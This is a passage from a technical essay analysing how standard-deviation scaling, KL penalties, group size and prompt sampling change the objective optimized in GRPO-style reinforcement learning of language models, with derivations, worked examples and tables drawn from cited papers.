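and the squared terms cancel, leaving $t=0.1616/0.344\approx0.47$. Scaled training gives up 9.4 percentage points on A to gain 4.7 on B. The objectives $\log p$ and $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ put even more weight on B and push $t$ all the way to 1, where average accuracy is 26%.

The result depends on group size. With groups of eight, scaled training also ends at $t=0$. Most groups of that size on a prompt with a 2% success rate contain no correct answer, and B's exact implied weight at $t=0$ is only about 2.6, against 1.9 for A. B gains one point for every two that A loses, so its weight would have to be more than twice A's to move $t$.

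Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, give a general condition for this kind of reversal. They define a prompt's agreement score as $a_x=\nabla p_x\cdot\nabla J$, where $J$ is average accuracy. A positive score means that a small update that improves this prompt also improves the average. If an update weights each prompt's gradient by $\omega_x$, average accuracy changes at a rate proportional to

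$$\mathbb{E}_x(\omega_x a_x)=\mathbb{E}_x(\omega_x)\,\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2+\operatorname{cov}(\omega_x,a_x).$$

The first term on the right is never negative, so average accuracy can fall only if the heavily weighted prompts tend to be those whose improvement lowers accuracy on the rest. In the example, A's agreement score is $+0.01$ and B's is $-0.005$. Their plain average is positive, but with the large-group weights at $t=0$ the average becomes $-0.008$. If no prompt in a data set has a negative score, a small enough update with any nonnegative weights still raises average accuracy.

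Barakat and colleagues developed the condition for pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. The gradient of pass@k weights each prompt by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. The identity holds for any weights, so it also applies to those that result from dividing by the standard deviation.

Barakat and colleagues tested whether prompts conflict in a real model by measuring gradients in the last hidden layer of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. From a sample of competition mathematics problems, they kept 86 that the model solved less than 10% of the time and 464 that it solved more than 85% of the time. Most of the hard problems had negative agreement scores, and most of the easy ones had positive scores. The average score was positive with equal weights and negative with pass@k weights. Keeping only the two extremes makes a conflict easier to find. The selection also has more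 than five easy problems for every hard one, so the average gradient mostly reflects the easy ones.

They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on pass@8 without selecting problems by difficulty. Over five runs of 500 steps, pass@8 on held-out problems rose by 1.65 percentage points, while average single-attempt accuracy fell by 2.40 points, from 70.1% to 67.7%. The cosine between the two objectives' gradients went from $+0.03$ to $-0.25$, so by the end an update toward better pass@8 was also one toward worse single-attempt accuracy. The performance changes are measured against the starting model, not a parallel run trained on plain accuracy, so other effects of training may account for part of the drop in accuracy. The change in the gradients' angle is better evidence that the two objectives conflict.

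However, pass@8 weights are much more extreme than GRPO's. A prompt with a 5% success rate gets 89 times the weight of one at 50% under pass@8, compared with 2.3 times under GRPO's scaling in large groups. The training experiment therefore shows that reweighting can reduce a language model's average accuracy, but not that GRPO's milder weights do so.

Their toy example shows how much the strength of the weights matters. Two prompts look almost identical to the policy but need opposite answers, and the policy succeeds 86% of the time on one and 10% on the other. One large step to optimize pass@10 raises it from 0.83 to 0.95 but lowers average accuracy from 48% to 46%. Dividing by the standard deviation would give the prompts weights of about 2.9 and 3.3. These are too similar to reverse the update, which would still favor the easier prompt and raise average accuracy.

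### A penalty for leaving the reference model

With a KL penalty, the scaled and unscaled objectives can favor different policies even when there is only one prompt. The policy is penalized for moving away from the reference policy toward better answers, and scaling changes how much reward it gains by doing so.

Suppose that the policy can take any distribution over the possible answers, and hold $\sigma$ at its current value for one round of training. If the trainer adds the penalty after normalization with coefficient $\beta$, the new policy maximizes

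$$\frac1\sigma\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The probabilities must add up to 1, so at the maximum the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ is the same for every answer. This makes $r(y)/\sigma-\beta\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$ a constant, and therefore

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta\sigma}\right).$$

Without scaling, the exponent is $r(y)/\beta$, so scaling has the same effect as changing the coefficient from $\beta$ to $\beta\sigma$. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) observe the same effect for GRPO's own penalty in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*. The new policy has a different $\sigma$, which is used in the next round. A policy is a fixed point if using its own $\sigma$ produces the same policy again.

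Consider two answers whose rewards differ by a gap $d$, and a reference model that chooses each half the time. If the policy gives the better answer with probability $q$, then $\sigma=d\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. The fixed point satisfies

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{d}{\beta\sigma}=\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{q(1-q)}},$$

in which the gap has canceled. With $\beta=2$ and a start at $q=0.5$, successive rounds give 73.1%, 75.5% and 76.2%, and the sequence converges to about 76%. It does so whether the better answer is worth one full point more or only 0.02. Without scaling, the optimum satisfies $\log\frac{q}{1-q}=d/\beta$, which gives 62% for a gap of 1 and 50.2% for a gap of 0.02.

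For smaller $\beta$ the scaled process has no such resting point. Rearranging the condition gives

$$\frac1\beta=\sqrt{q(1-q)}\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The right-hand side is at most about 0.663, reached near $q=0.92$, so a solution exists only if $\beta$ is at least 1.51. For smaller $\beta$, every round increases $q$ and the policy approaches certainty, because $\sigma$ shrinks as the policy concentrates on one answer, which weakens the effective penalty. Near $q=1$, the scaled reward's push grows like $1/\sqrt{1-q}$, while the KL penalty's pull grows only logarithmically. Even at $\beta=2$, there is a second, unstable solution near $q=0.986$, and a policy that starts above it also approaches certainty.

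For 0/1 rewards, Mroueh (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the corresponding recursion for a prompt's success probability:

$$p_n=\left[1+\frac{1-p_{\text{ref}}}{p_{\text{ref}}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\varepsilon}}\right)\right]^{-1}.$$

In this recursion, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's success probability and $\varepsilon$ is the usual small constant, here added to the variance. Setting $p_{\text{ref}}=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0$ gives the two-answer condition above. Mroueh proves that every fixed point lies above $p_{\text{ref}}$, and that the recursion converges to a fixed point $p$ from nearby starting points if $\beta$ exceeds a bound. For $\varepsilon=0$, the bound is $|2p-1|/(2\sqrt{p(1-p)})$. This is 0.62 at the 76% solution and about 4.1 at the 98.6% solution, so only the 76% solution is stable with $\beta=2$.

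With a positive $\varepsilon$, the recursion always has a fixed point below 1, because $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the exponent to $1/(\beta\sqrt\varepsilon)$. But typical values of $\varepsilon$ are so small that the fixed point can still be very close to 1. For $\beta=1$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, the limit is 316, and the fixed point differs from 1 by roughly $e^{-316}$.

#### GRPO's own penalty

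The penalty in GRPO is not quite the one in this derivation. For each sampled response $y$, GRPO computes

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}-1.$$

Averaged over the current policy's responses, this equals the KL divergence from the policy to the reference. But the trainer differentiates the expression with the responses held fixed, which leaves out the effect of a change in the policy on which responses it produces. Vojnovic and Yun show that the resulting gradient is that of the divergence with the two models swapped, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. For two answers and a 50/50 reference, scaled training in large groups then settles where

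$$\beta\,\frac{q-\tfrac12}{q(1-q)}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

The equation again does not contain the gap, and $\beta=2$ gives 72% instead of 76%. As $q$ approaches 1, the left-hand side grows like $1/(1-q)$, faster than the right-hand side, so this penalty has an interior fixed point for every positive $\beta$. Without scaling, the right-hand side becomes $d$.

The following table shows the final probability of the better answer under each of the two penalties, at $\beta=2$ and $\beta=0.04$. Vojnovic and Yun give 0.04 as the default in TRL, a widely used training library from Hugging Face.

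| $\beta$ | Reward gap | Ideal KL, unscaled | Ideal KL, scaled | GRPO penalty, unscaled | GRPO penalty, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 62% | 76% | 62% | 72% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50% | 76% | 50% | 72% |
| 0.04 | 1 | over 99.9% | approaches 100% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 62% | approaches 100% | 62% | over 99.9% |

With the small $\beta$ and a full-point reward gap, all four methods choose the better answer almost every time. When the gap is 0.02, the unscaled policy still chooses the worse answer 38% of the time, because the small improvement does not justify moving further from the reference. With scaling, the policy almost never chooses the worse answer. Lowering $\beta$ therefore makes scaling matter less for large reward differences and more for small ones.

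The outcome changes again if the trainer subtracts the true KL penalty from the reward before normalizing. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* treats this placement as an error, because its intended objective is the arcsine minus an unweighted penalty. But the placement helps a trainer who wants average reward minus the KL penalty, because it preserves the optimum for a single prompt. At the unscaled optimum, $r(y)-\beta\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$ is the same for every answer, so all advantages are zero. Close to that optimum, the division enlarges tiny remaining differences to full size, which can keep the policy moving around it. Prompts that share parameters also remain unequally weighted.

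#### Equal room to move

Standardizing rewards under a KL penalty may help with hard prompts. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) compares how far the optimal policy moves from its starting point with raw and with standardized 0/1 rewards. When $\beta$ is large, the KL divergence is about $p(1-p)/(2\beta^2)$ with raw rewards and $1/(2\beta^2)$ with standardized ones, where $p$ is the initial success probability. With raw rewards, the policy therefore moves only about a fifth as far, by this measure, on a prompt that starts at 5% success as on one that starts at 50%. With standardized rewards, it moves about equally far on both. This is useful if the designer wants equal movement on every prompt, but it does not maximize average reward for a given total movement.

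*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* provides evidence that scaling can change the policy a language model learns. The paper uses a bonus for diverse answers instead of a KL penalty, so training can settle on a mixture of two answers. In groups of four, the predicted probability of one answer is 0.875 without scaling and 0.686 with it. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with scaling reached 0.695. In groups of eight, the predictions were 0.792 and 0.713, and the model trained with scaling reached 0.717. The effect was smaller on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of opinion-survey questions, where scaling made no clear difference with pairs and gave slightly worse results with groups of four.

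### Runs that stop early

Many runs end long before they reach a fixed point. Mroueh trained a model with half a billion parameters on grade-school math for one pass through the data, with $\beta=0.1$. Success on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. The recursion predicts near-certain success at this $\beta$ on any prompt that the reference model solves at least once in a million attempts. But it assumes the policy can change freely on every prompt, while the real network had to generalize to new questions from a short run. In such a run, the path of training matters more than the fixed point, and an objective that favors some prompts will improve them sooner.

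Bay and Yearick simulated training with and without scaling on 6,000 prompts, each with its own single-parameter policy. They drew the initial success rates from the Big-Math data set and trained for 150 steps with groups of eight. On the quarter of prompts with the lowest initial success rates, average success reached 0.99 with scaling and 0.88 without it. Each policy can reach a success rate of 1 independently of the others, so the gap reflects how fast the policies improved, not a difference in the final optimum.

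Part of the gap comes from larger steps in general. Dividing by $\sigma$, which is at most 0.5 for 0/1 rewards, makes every update at least twice as long at the same learning rate. Bay and Yearick report no comparison with matched step sizes, but a calculation for very large groups separates the two effects. In their one-parameter policies, the success rate grows by about $\eta\,(p(1-p))^{3/2}$ per step with scaling and by $\eta\,(p(1-p))^2$ without it, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Integrating these rates gives the number of steps needed to raise a prompt from 5% to 50%:

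$$\int_{0.05}^{0.5}\frac{dp}{\eta\,(p(1-p))^{3/2}}\approx\frac{8.3}{\eta},\qquad \int_{0.05}^{0.5}\frac{dp}{\eta\,(p(1-p))^{2}}\approx\frac{24.8}{\eta}.$$

Unscaled training takes three times as many steps as scaled training. Doubling the unscaled method's learning rate makes the two equally fast at $p=0.5$ and reduces the total to 1.5 times as many steps. So in this calculation, the higher learning rate removes about three quarters of the extra steps. The rest come from the different weighting of hard prompts.

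The simulation cannot show how faster progress on hard prompts would affect performance on other problems. Each prompt has its own parameters, so learning a hard prompt can't worsen performance on an easy one or improve it on a similar problem outside the training set. Raising the learning rate is also safer than in a network, where a large update for one prompt can disturb thousands of others. Bay and Yearick name a full language-model run as the next test and leave open whether extra weight on the hardest prompts improves generalization.

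Even when training stops early, a scaled update can reach higher average accuracy than the unscaled one. The unscaled update gives the steepest immediate increase in average accuracy, but a prompt with a 2% success rate improves slowly at first and faster once correct answers become more common. Giving that prompt more weight early can therefore lead to higher average accuracy later in the run, such as after 150 steps.

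### Giving hard prompts more weight on purpose

Average accuracy is not always the right goal. A system that can make several attempts at a programming task and test each one benefits from rare successes, so pass@k is a sensible objective. A designer may also care more about new abilities than about the reliability of familiar ones, or may know that difficult requests are more common in use than in the training data. Barakat and colleagues say single-attempt accuracy is favored when time or money per request is limited, when there is no dependable way to check answers, or when a good first answer is needed as a fallback.

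In the two-prompt example, each point gained on B lowers A by two points. If a point on B is always worth more to the designer than two on A, the best setting is $t=1$, and if it is always worth less, the best setting is $t=0$. Scaling leads to $t=0.47$ because B's implied weight falls from 3.5 times A's to twice A's as B improves. A designer would want that compromise only if the value of further gains on B declined in the same way.

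Standard-deviation scaling is also a poor way to favor hard prompts, because in large groups it gives a prompt at 95% success the same extra weight as one at 5%. Davis and Recht describe a more direct method for 0/1 rewards. To aim for an objective $h(p)$, the trainer sets the advantage of a correct answer minus that of a wrong one to $h'(s/(G-1))$, where $s$ is the number of correct answers among the other $G-1$ responses. As groups grow, the implied objective converges to $h$, up to a constant.

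For pass@2, where $h(p)=1-(1-p)^2$, the method is exact at every group size. The slope is $2(1-p)$, and the share of correct answers among the other responses is an unbiased estimate of $p$, so the trainer can multiply each response's leave-one-out advantage by twice the share of wrong answers among the others. In a group of eight, the multiplier is $2\times6/7\approx1.71$ if one of the other seven responses is correct, and 0.29 if six are. Hard prompts get more weight and easy ones less, in proportions set by the pass@2 objective.

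## How small groups distort the weights further

The arcsine objective describes very large groups, but many runs sample only eight or sixteen responses per prompt. In the two-prompt example above, groups of eight led to a different policy than large groups did. A prompt's true standard deviation is unknown, so the trainer estimates it from the same few rewards that it then divides by the estimate. Survey statisticians call such a quotient of two sample quantities a *ratio estimator*, and it is biased in small samples.

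### The bias of a ratio

Suppose a surveyor wants to know what share of their income households spend on food. The natural estimate is the sample's mean food spending $\bar y$ divided by its mean income $\bar x$. This ratio varies little from sample to sample if $y_i/x_i$ is nearly the same for every household, as Shalabh notes in *Ratio & Product Methods of Estimation*, but its average over samples can still differ from the true value.

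Let $\bar Y$ and $\bar X$ be the population means and $R=\bar Y/\bar X$ the true ratio. The error of the estimate is

$$\frac{\bar y}{\bar x}-R=\frac{\bar y-R\bar x}{\bar x}.$$

The numerator on the right averages to zero, but the quotient generally does not, because the denominator varies too. Replacing $1/\bar x$ with its first-order approximation around $\bar X$ and averaging gives

$$\text{bias}\approx\frac{R\operatorname{Var}(\bar x)-\operatorname{Cov}(\bar y,\bar x)}{\bar X^2}.$$

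The variance term comes from the curvature of $1/x$. Halving a denominator doubles the ratio, while raising it by half lowers the ratio by only a third, so random variation in the denominator raises a positive ratio on average. The covariance term lowers the average ratio when the two means rise together, because samples with large numerators then also have large denominators. If $\bar y$ equals $R\bar x$ in every sample, the two terms cancel. Both terms are inversely proportional to the sample size.

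Hartley and Ross found a bound that needs no approximation. Since $\bar x$ times the ratio is $\bar y$, the covariance between the ratio and its denominator is $\bar Y-\bar X\,\mathbb E(\bar y/\bar x)$. Rearranging,

$$\text{bias}=-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\bar y/\bar x,\;\bar x)}{\bar X},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{|\text{bias}|}{\operatorname{SD}(\bar y/\bar x)}\le\frac{\operatorname{SD}(\bar x)}{\bar X},$$

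because no correlation exceeds 1 in size. If the denominator's standard deviation is a tenth of its mean, the bias is at most a tenth of the ratio's own standard deviation.

### Why the numerator and the divisor rise together

For one prompt, the scaled update is $N/S$, where

$$N=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^G (r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

and $S$ is the group's standard deviation. Every reward enters both, so the two are correlated.

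The connection is strong for a prompt with a 5% success rate and groups of eight answers. The true standard deviation of the prompt's rewards is 0.22. About two thirds of the groups contain no correct answer, so both $N$ and $S$ are zero. A group that produces an update has at least one correct and one wrong answer, which makes $S$ at least 0.33. The trainer therefore divides by at least 1.5 times the true standard deviation for every group that produces an update.

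Bay and Yearick simulate a one-parameter policy whose success probability is a logistic function of the parameter. The difference between the mean gradients of correct and incorrect answers is exactly 1. Bay and Yearick's identity for a single group then gives $N = S^2$, so the update $N/S$ equals $S$. For the 5% prompt, $N$ averages 0.042 and $S$ averages 0.117. The ratio of these averages is 0.354, but the average of the ratio is 0.117. The difference, −0.236, reaches the Hartley–Ross bound exactly because the ratio and its denominator are equal and therefore perfectly correlated.

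The textbook first-order formula gives a bias of only −0.017. It assumes that the denominator stays close to its mean, but here the denominator's standard deviation is 1.4 times its mean. The formula is therefore of little use on hard prompts with small groups. With 0/1 rewards it is also unnecessary, because the exact average is a short sum.

### The exact weight for 0/1 rewards

The number of correct answers $k$ in a group follows a binomial distribution. Averaging $S=\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ over it gives Bay and Yearick's expected update for the one-parameter policy:

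$$\mathbb E(S)=\frac1G\sum_{k=1}^{G-1}\binom Gk p^k(1-p)^{G-k}\sqrt{k(G-k)}.$$

The true gradient $\nabla p$ in that policy is $p(1-p)$, so the implied weight is $\mathbb E(S)/(p(1-p))$. By Davis and Recht's theorem, the weight depends only on the advantage rule, $G$ and $p$, so the same formula holds for a language model with billions of parameters.

As $G$ grows, the observed share of correct answers settles at $p$ and $\mathbb E(S)$ approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the arcsine result. For finite groups the average is lower, because $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$ is a concave function of the observed share $\mu$. Its second derivative at $p$ is $-\tfrac14(p(1-p))^{-3/2}$ and the variance of $\mu$ is $p(1-p)/G$. Half their product gives the leading correction:

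$$\mathbb E(S)\approx\sqrt{p(1-p)}\left(1-\frac{1}{8Gp(1-p)}\right).$$

At $p=0.05$ and $G=8$, the factor in brackets is 0.67. The exact sum gives 0.54, so this expansion is also too high when many groups have all their rewards equal. At $p=0.5$, groups of eight reach 93% of the large-group value.

So the loss is greatest on the prompts that scaling upweights most. The table below gives the exact implied weights. A success rate of 95% has the same weight as one of 5%.

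| Group size | Weight at $p=0.05$ | Weight at $p=0.5$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.71 | 1.62 | 1.06 |
| 8 | 2.47 | 1.86 | 1.33 |
| 16 | 3.27 | 1.93 | 1.69 |
| 64 | 4.34 | 1.98 | 2.19 |
| Very large | 4.59 | 2.00 | 2.29 |

Small groups undo much of the extra weight on extreme prompts. With groups of eight, a gain of one percentage point at a 5% success rate counts a third more than the same gain at 50%, whereas under the arcsine it counts 2.3 times as much. The weight is also capped at $\sqrt{G-1}$ (2.6 for groups of eight), which it approaches as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, while the arcsine's weight grows without limit. DeepSeek's original groups of 64 come close to the arcsine, but the same formula with groups of eight is closer to plain accuracy.

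Changing $G$ therefore changes the objective and can change the trained policy. In the two-prompt example, scaled training lowers accuracy on the easier prompt, A, only if the weight of the harder prompt, B, is more than twice A's. With groups of 16, B's weight starts at about 3.6 and A's at about 2.0, so the policy stays at the setting with the highest average accuracy, 31%. With groups of 32, B's weight is about 4.8, and training moves the policy to a setting near $t=0.3$, where the average is 29.5%. Doubling the group size to reduce noise would therefore make the policy in this example less accurate, even with the same data, rewards and learning rate.

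### How large a group has to be

Bay and Yearick use the correction to derive a rule for choosing $G$. A group needs about $1/(8\delta p(1-p))$ responses for its update to come within a fraction $\delta$ of the large-group update. They also compute the exact number required.

| Success probability | For 90% | For 95% | For 99% | Rule of thumb for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 11 | 51 | 10 |
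| 0.3 or 0.7 | 9 | 14 | 61 | 12 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 22 | 36 | 144 | 28 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 42 | 69 | 273 | 53 |

A prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time needs 69 responses to reach 95% of its large-group update, six times as many as a prompt it solves 50% of the time. Bay and Yearick conclude that a uniform group size allocates too many responses to prompts of middling difficulty and too few to the easiest and hardest prompts.

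That conclusion holds only if the trainer wants the arcsine objective. If the goal is average accuracy, the shortfall on extreme prompts is an improvement. Centering alone yields $(G-1)/G$ of the true gradient at every difficulty, so 20 responses reach 95% on every prompt, and a larger learning rate makes up the missing 5%. If the trainer keeps the division and follows the table, with 69 responses for the 5% prompt and 11 for the 50% prompt, the 5% prompt gets the full 2.3 times the weight of the 50% prompt, compared with only about a third more weight in groups of eight.

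Larger groups also give less noisy gradients and are less likely to produce no gradient at all, but they take more compute to sample. Zhou and colleagues derive a group size that maximizes performance and find that it depends on the training data and the model's architecture, not on the training budget. Choosing a group size is purely a matter of efficiency unless the update is scaled, in which case it also affects how much hard prompts count.

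### Groups of two

With two responses, scaling keeps only the sign of the reward difference, so the advantages are always +1 and −1.

With 0/1 rewards, dividing by the standard deviation loses nothing in groups of two. Two unequal rewards always differ by 1, so the division only doubles every advantage, and the objective is plain accuracy. The objective is also plain accuracy for groups of three, because every mixed group has the same standard deviation, $\sqrt2/3$. The difficulty weighting first appears in groups of four.

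With graded rewards, a pair records only which response won. Vojnovic and Yun show what training then pursues. Leaving aside ties, the reward part of the objective is

$$2\,\Pr(\text{a response from the new policy beats one from the old policy})-1.$$

Up to constants, this objective is also the reward part of Nash learning from human feedback, which learns from pairwise judgments instead of numerical scores. The objective suits a designer who trusts a grader's ranking but not the size of its scores.

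Scaled training with pairs of responses can favor an answer that wins more often over one that earns more on average. Suppose answer A always earns 0.6, while answer B earns 0.55 four times out of five and 1 otherwise. B has the higher average, 0.64, but A wins 80% of their comparisons. Scaled training with pairs therefore moves the policy toward A, while unscaled training moves it toward B. Scaled training with very large groups also moves it toward B, because the expected update is then the true gradient divided by a positive number.

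Vojnovic and Yun also work out where the policy settles under GRPO's own penalty for leaving the reference model. Let $\gamma$ be A's probability of winning minus its probability of losing. If the reference model chooses A with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the trained policy chooses it with probability

$$\frac12\left(1-\frac\beta\gamma+\sqrt{\Big(1-\frac\beta\gamma\Big)^2+\frac{4\beta}{\gamma}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right).$$

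In the example, $\gamma=0.8-0.2=0.6$. With $\beta=0.3$ and a reference model that chooses evenly, the policy ends up giving the answer with the lower average reward 81% of the time.

If rewards are fixed numbers, the better answer always wins and $\gamma=1$. At $\beta=2$ and an even reference, a policy trained on pairs then gives the better answer 62% of the time, regardless of the reward gap. Scaled training with very large groups reached 72% under the same penalty. Unscaled training with large groups would also reach 62% if the better answer were worth a full point more, so training on pairs in effect treats every gap, even one of 0.02, as a full point.

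The win probability is measured against the old policy, which changes after every step. With three or more distinct rewards, no fixed function of the policy can replace it as the objective. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the policy chooses the middle one with probability $a$ and the best with probability $b$. The expected update then pushes $a$ with strength $1-b$ and $b$ with strength $1+a$. If these were the slopes of a single function, differentiating the first by $b$ and the second by $a$ would give the same result, but they give −1 and +1. This mismatch means the update has a rotational component, and *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* finds the same kind of rotation when rewards compare responses within a group and one response's gain is the other's loss.

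### The constant in the denominator

Implementations divide by $S+\varepsilon$ instead of $S$, and as Davis and Recht found, a larger $\varepsilon$ moves the objective toward plain accuracy. In large groups, the implied weight becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}+\varepsilon}.$$

When $\varepsilon$ is much larger than the standard deviation, every prompt has a weight of nearly $1/\varepsilon$. The next table shows the weight at a 5% success rate relative to the weight at 50%.

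| $\varepsilon$ | Very large groups | Groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.29 | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | 1.89 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 1.23 | 1.09 |

Adding a constant such as 0.0001 to the standard deviation has practically no effect when rewards are 0 or 1, because the smallest nonzero standard deviation in a group of eight is 0.33, thousands of times larger. The constant changes the weights noticeably only if it is about as large as the standard deviation. A constant that large also shrinks every update, so a fair comparison needs a higher learning rate.

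Graded rewards can have much smaller standard deviations, and then even a modest constant matters. The earlier rewards of 0.70 and 0.72 have a standard deviation of 0.01. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, their advantages shrink from ±1 to ±0.09, while those for rewards of 0 and 1 shrink only to ±0.83. The second pair's advantages are then about nine times as large as the first's, compared with fifty times without scaling by the standard deviation.

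This compromise makes the result depend on the reward's units again, which scaling was meant to prevent. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing $\varepsilon$ by ten, so a constant chosen for one grader can be far too large or too small for another. The effect also depends on where the constant is added. Adding 0.01 to the variance before taking the square root gives a minimum divisor of 0.1, while adding 0.01 to the standard deviation gives a minimum of only 0.01.

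### Are advantages biased against hard prompts?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that small groups give hard prompts too little weight even without scaling. They compare each centered advantage $r_i-\bar r$ with the ideal $r_i-p$, where $p$ is the policy's true success probability. The error is $p-\bar r$, the same for every response in the group.

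Their main theorem concerns a fixed prompt and policy, at least two independent responses and 0/1 rewards with $0<p<1$. It applies only to mixed groups, those with at least one correct and one wrong answer. Among these, the average error is

$$\mathbb E(p-\bar r\mid\text{mixed})=p-\frac{p-p^G}{1-(1-p)^G-p^G}.$$

This is negative for $p$ below one half, zero at one half and positive above it. Without the condition, as Yang and colleagues state, the group mean averages exactly $p$ and the average error is zero.

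The theorem describes a selection effect. A mixed group of eight contains at least one success, so its mean is at least 12.5%. If the true success rate is 5%, the mean is too high in every mixed group, and it averages 14.9%. Groups with no successes would balance this, but the condition excludes them. The effect almost vanishes when the success rate is closer to 50%. At 40%, the average error with groups of eight is only 0.006.

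Yang and colleagues also give separate averages for correct and wrong answers. For the 5% prompt and groups of eight, these are as follows.

| Response | Ideal centered advantage | Average in mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Wrong | −0.05 | −0.15 |

They take the first row to mean that training gives too little weight to correct answers on hard prompts. But 0.83 is 7/8 of 0.95, and group-mean centering shrinks the gradient on every prompt by that same factor, $(G-1)/G$. At a 50% success rate, the ratio of actual to ideal weight is 88%. So correct answers on the hard prompt lose almost no weight relative to those on a medium one, and a higher learning rate offsets the common factor. The large relative error is in the wrong answers, which get nearly three times their ideal penalty.

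Even that doesn't bias an ordinary unscaled run. For this prompt, 34% of groups are mixed, and their average update is 2.6 times the true gradient. The other 66% contribute nothing, so the overall average is 7/8 of the true gradient, as on any other prompt. The conditional result would describe the updates directly only if the trainer replaced every unmixed group with a mixed one from the same prompt. The hard prompt would then gain weight, because its average update would be about three times as long.

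With scaling, the shortfall is real. Yang and colleagues prove that a correct answer's scaled advantage in a mixed group is, on average, below its ideal value of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ whenever $p$ is less than one half. For the 5% prompt, the average is 2.35, or 54% of the ideal 4.36. Bay and Yearick's sum gives the same 54% for the expected update, so the shortfall persists when silent groups are counted as zeros. Small groups therefore give hard prompts too little weight relative to the arcsine objective, although relative to average accuracy the scaled update still gives this prompt a third more weight than one at 50%.

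Yang and colleagues looked for the bias in a real model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They selected 50 prompts from each of two mathematics collections, all of which the model had answered correctly in exactly one of eight attempts, and then sampled 128 responses to each. On 24 prompts from one collection and 15 from the other, fewer than 16 of the 128 responses were correct, so the original group mean of one in eight had been too high. On the remaining 26 and 35, it was right or too low. These counts do not show that the group mean is usually too high on prompts with exactly one success, and selecting only those prompts is different from selecting all mixed groups.

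They also trained the same model with GRPO at two group sizes. Average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was 46.5% with groups of eight and 47.0% with groups of 16, with gains on four benchmarks and a small loss on the fifth. They present larger groups as a way to reduce estimation bias. But doubling the group size also doubled the number of responses sampled per prompt, reduced noise and left fewer groups without a learning signal. It also raised the weight of a prompt with a 5% success rate, relative to one with a 50% success rate, from 1.33 to 1.69. The half-point gain could come from any of these changes, or from chance.

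## Discarding and choosing prompts without changing the goal

A group whose answers all get the same reward costs as much to sample as any other and adds nothing to the update. With 0/1 rewards, the chance that a group of $G$ responses is silent is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

If every answer in a group gets the same reward, the group is silent. The chance of this for a group of eight is 66% at a 5% success rate and less than 1% at 50%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula for this chance to the success rates in Big-Math and found that 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64 would be silent. When they drew groups of eight directly from the recorded answers, 43% were silent.

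Llama-3.1-8B solved 11.2% of problems either never or always in 64 attempts. If their true success rates were exactly 0 or 1, these problems would give no training signal at any group size. But some probably have rates slightly above 0 or slightly below 1. A problem with a 2% success rate has a 27% chance of 64 failures in a row. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B succeeded in 26.5% of attempts on a set of training problems but solved 81.3% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts.

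Trainers therefore have good reason to replace groups that give no training signal, or to avoid sampling them. But this changes how often each prompt is used, which can change the goal just as scaling does.

### Weighting by the inverse of the sampling rate

Suppose that 90% of a data set is easy and 10% is hard, and the trainer wants half of every batch to be hard. The trainer can do this and still optimize the average over the original data set, by multiplying each easy prompt's update by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each hard prompt's by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. In general, if the run draws prompt $x$ with probability $s_x$ instead of $w_x$, the factor $w_x/s_x$ restores the original gradient:

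$$\sum_x s_x\,\frac{w_x}{s_x}\,\nabla J_x=\sum_x w_x\nabla J_x .$$

Survey statisticians call this Horvitz–Thompson weighting, after Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson, who published the general form in 1952. Each sampled unit is weighted by the inverse of its probability of selection. The estimate is unbiased if every unit that matters has some chance of selection and the weights use the actual selection probabilities. Choosing those probabilities badly makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

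Jerzy Neyman worked out the least noisy rates in 1934. If stratum $h$ has population share $W_h$, standard deviation $S_h$ and $n_h$ samples, the variance of the combined average is $\sum_h W_h^2S_h^2/n_h$. For a fixed total number of samples, this is smallest when one more sample would reduce the variance equally in every stratum. That requires $W_h^2S_h^2/n_h^2$ to be the same everywhere, so

$$n_h\propto W_hS_h .$$

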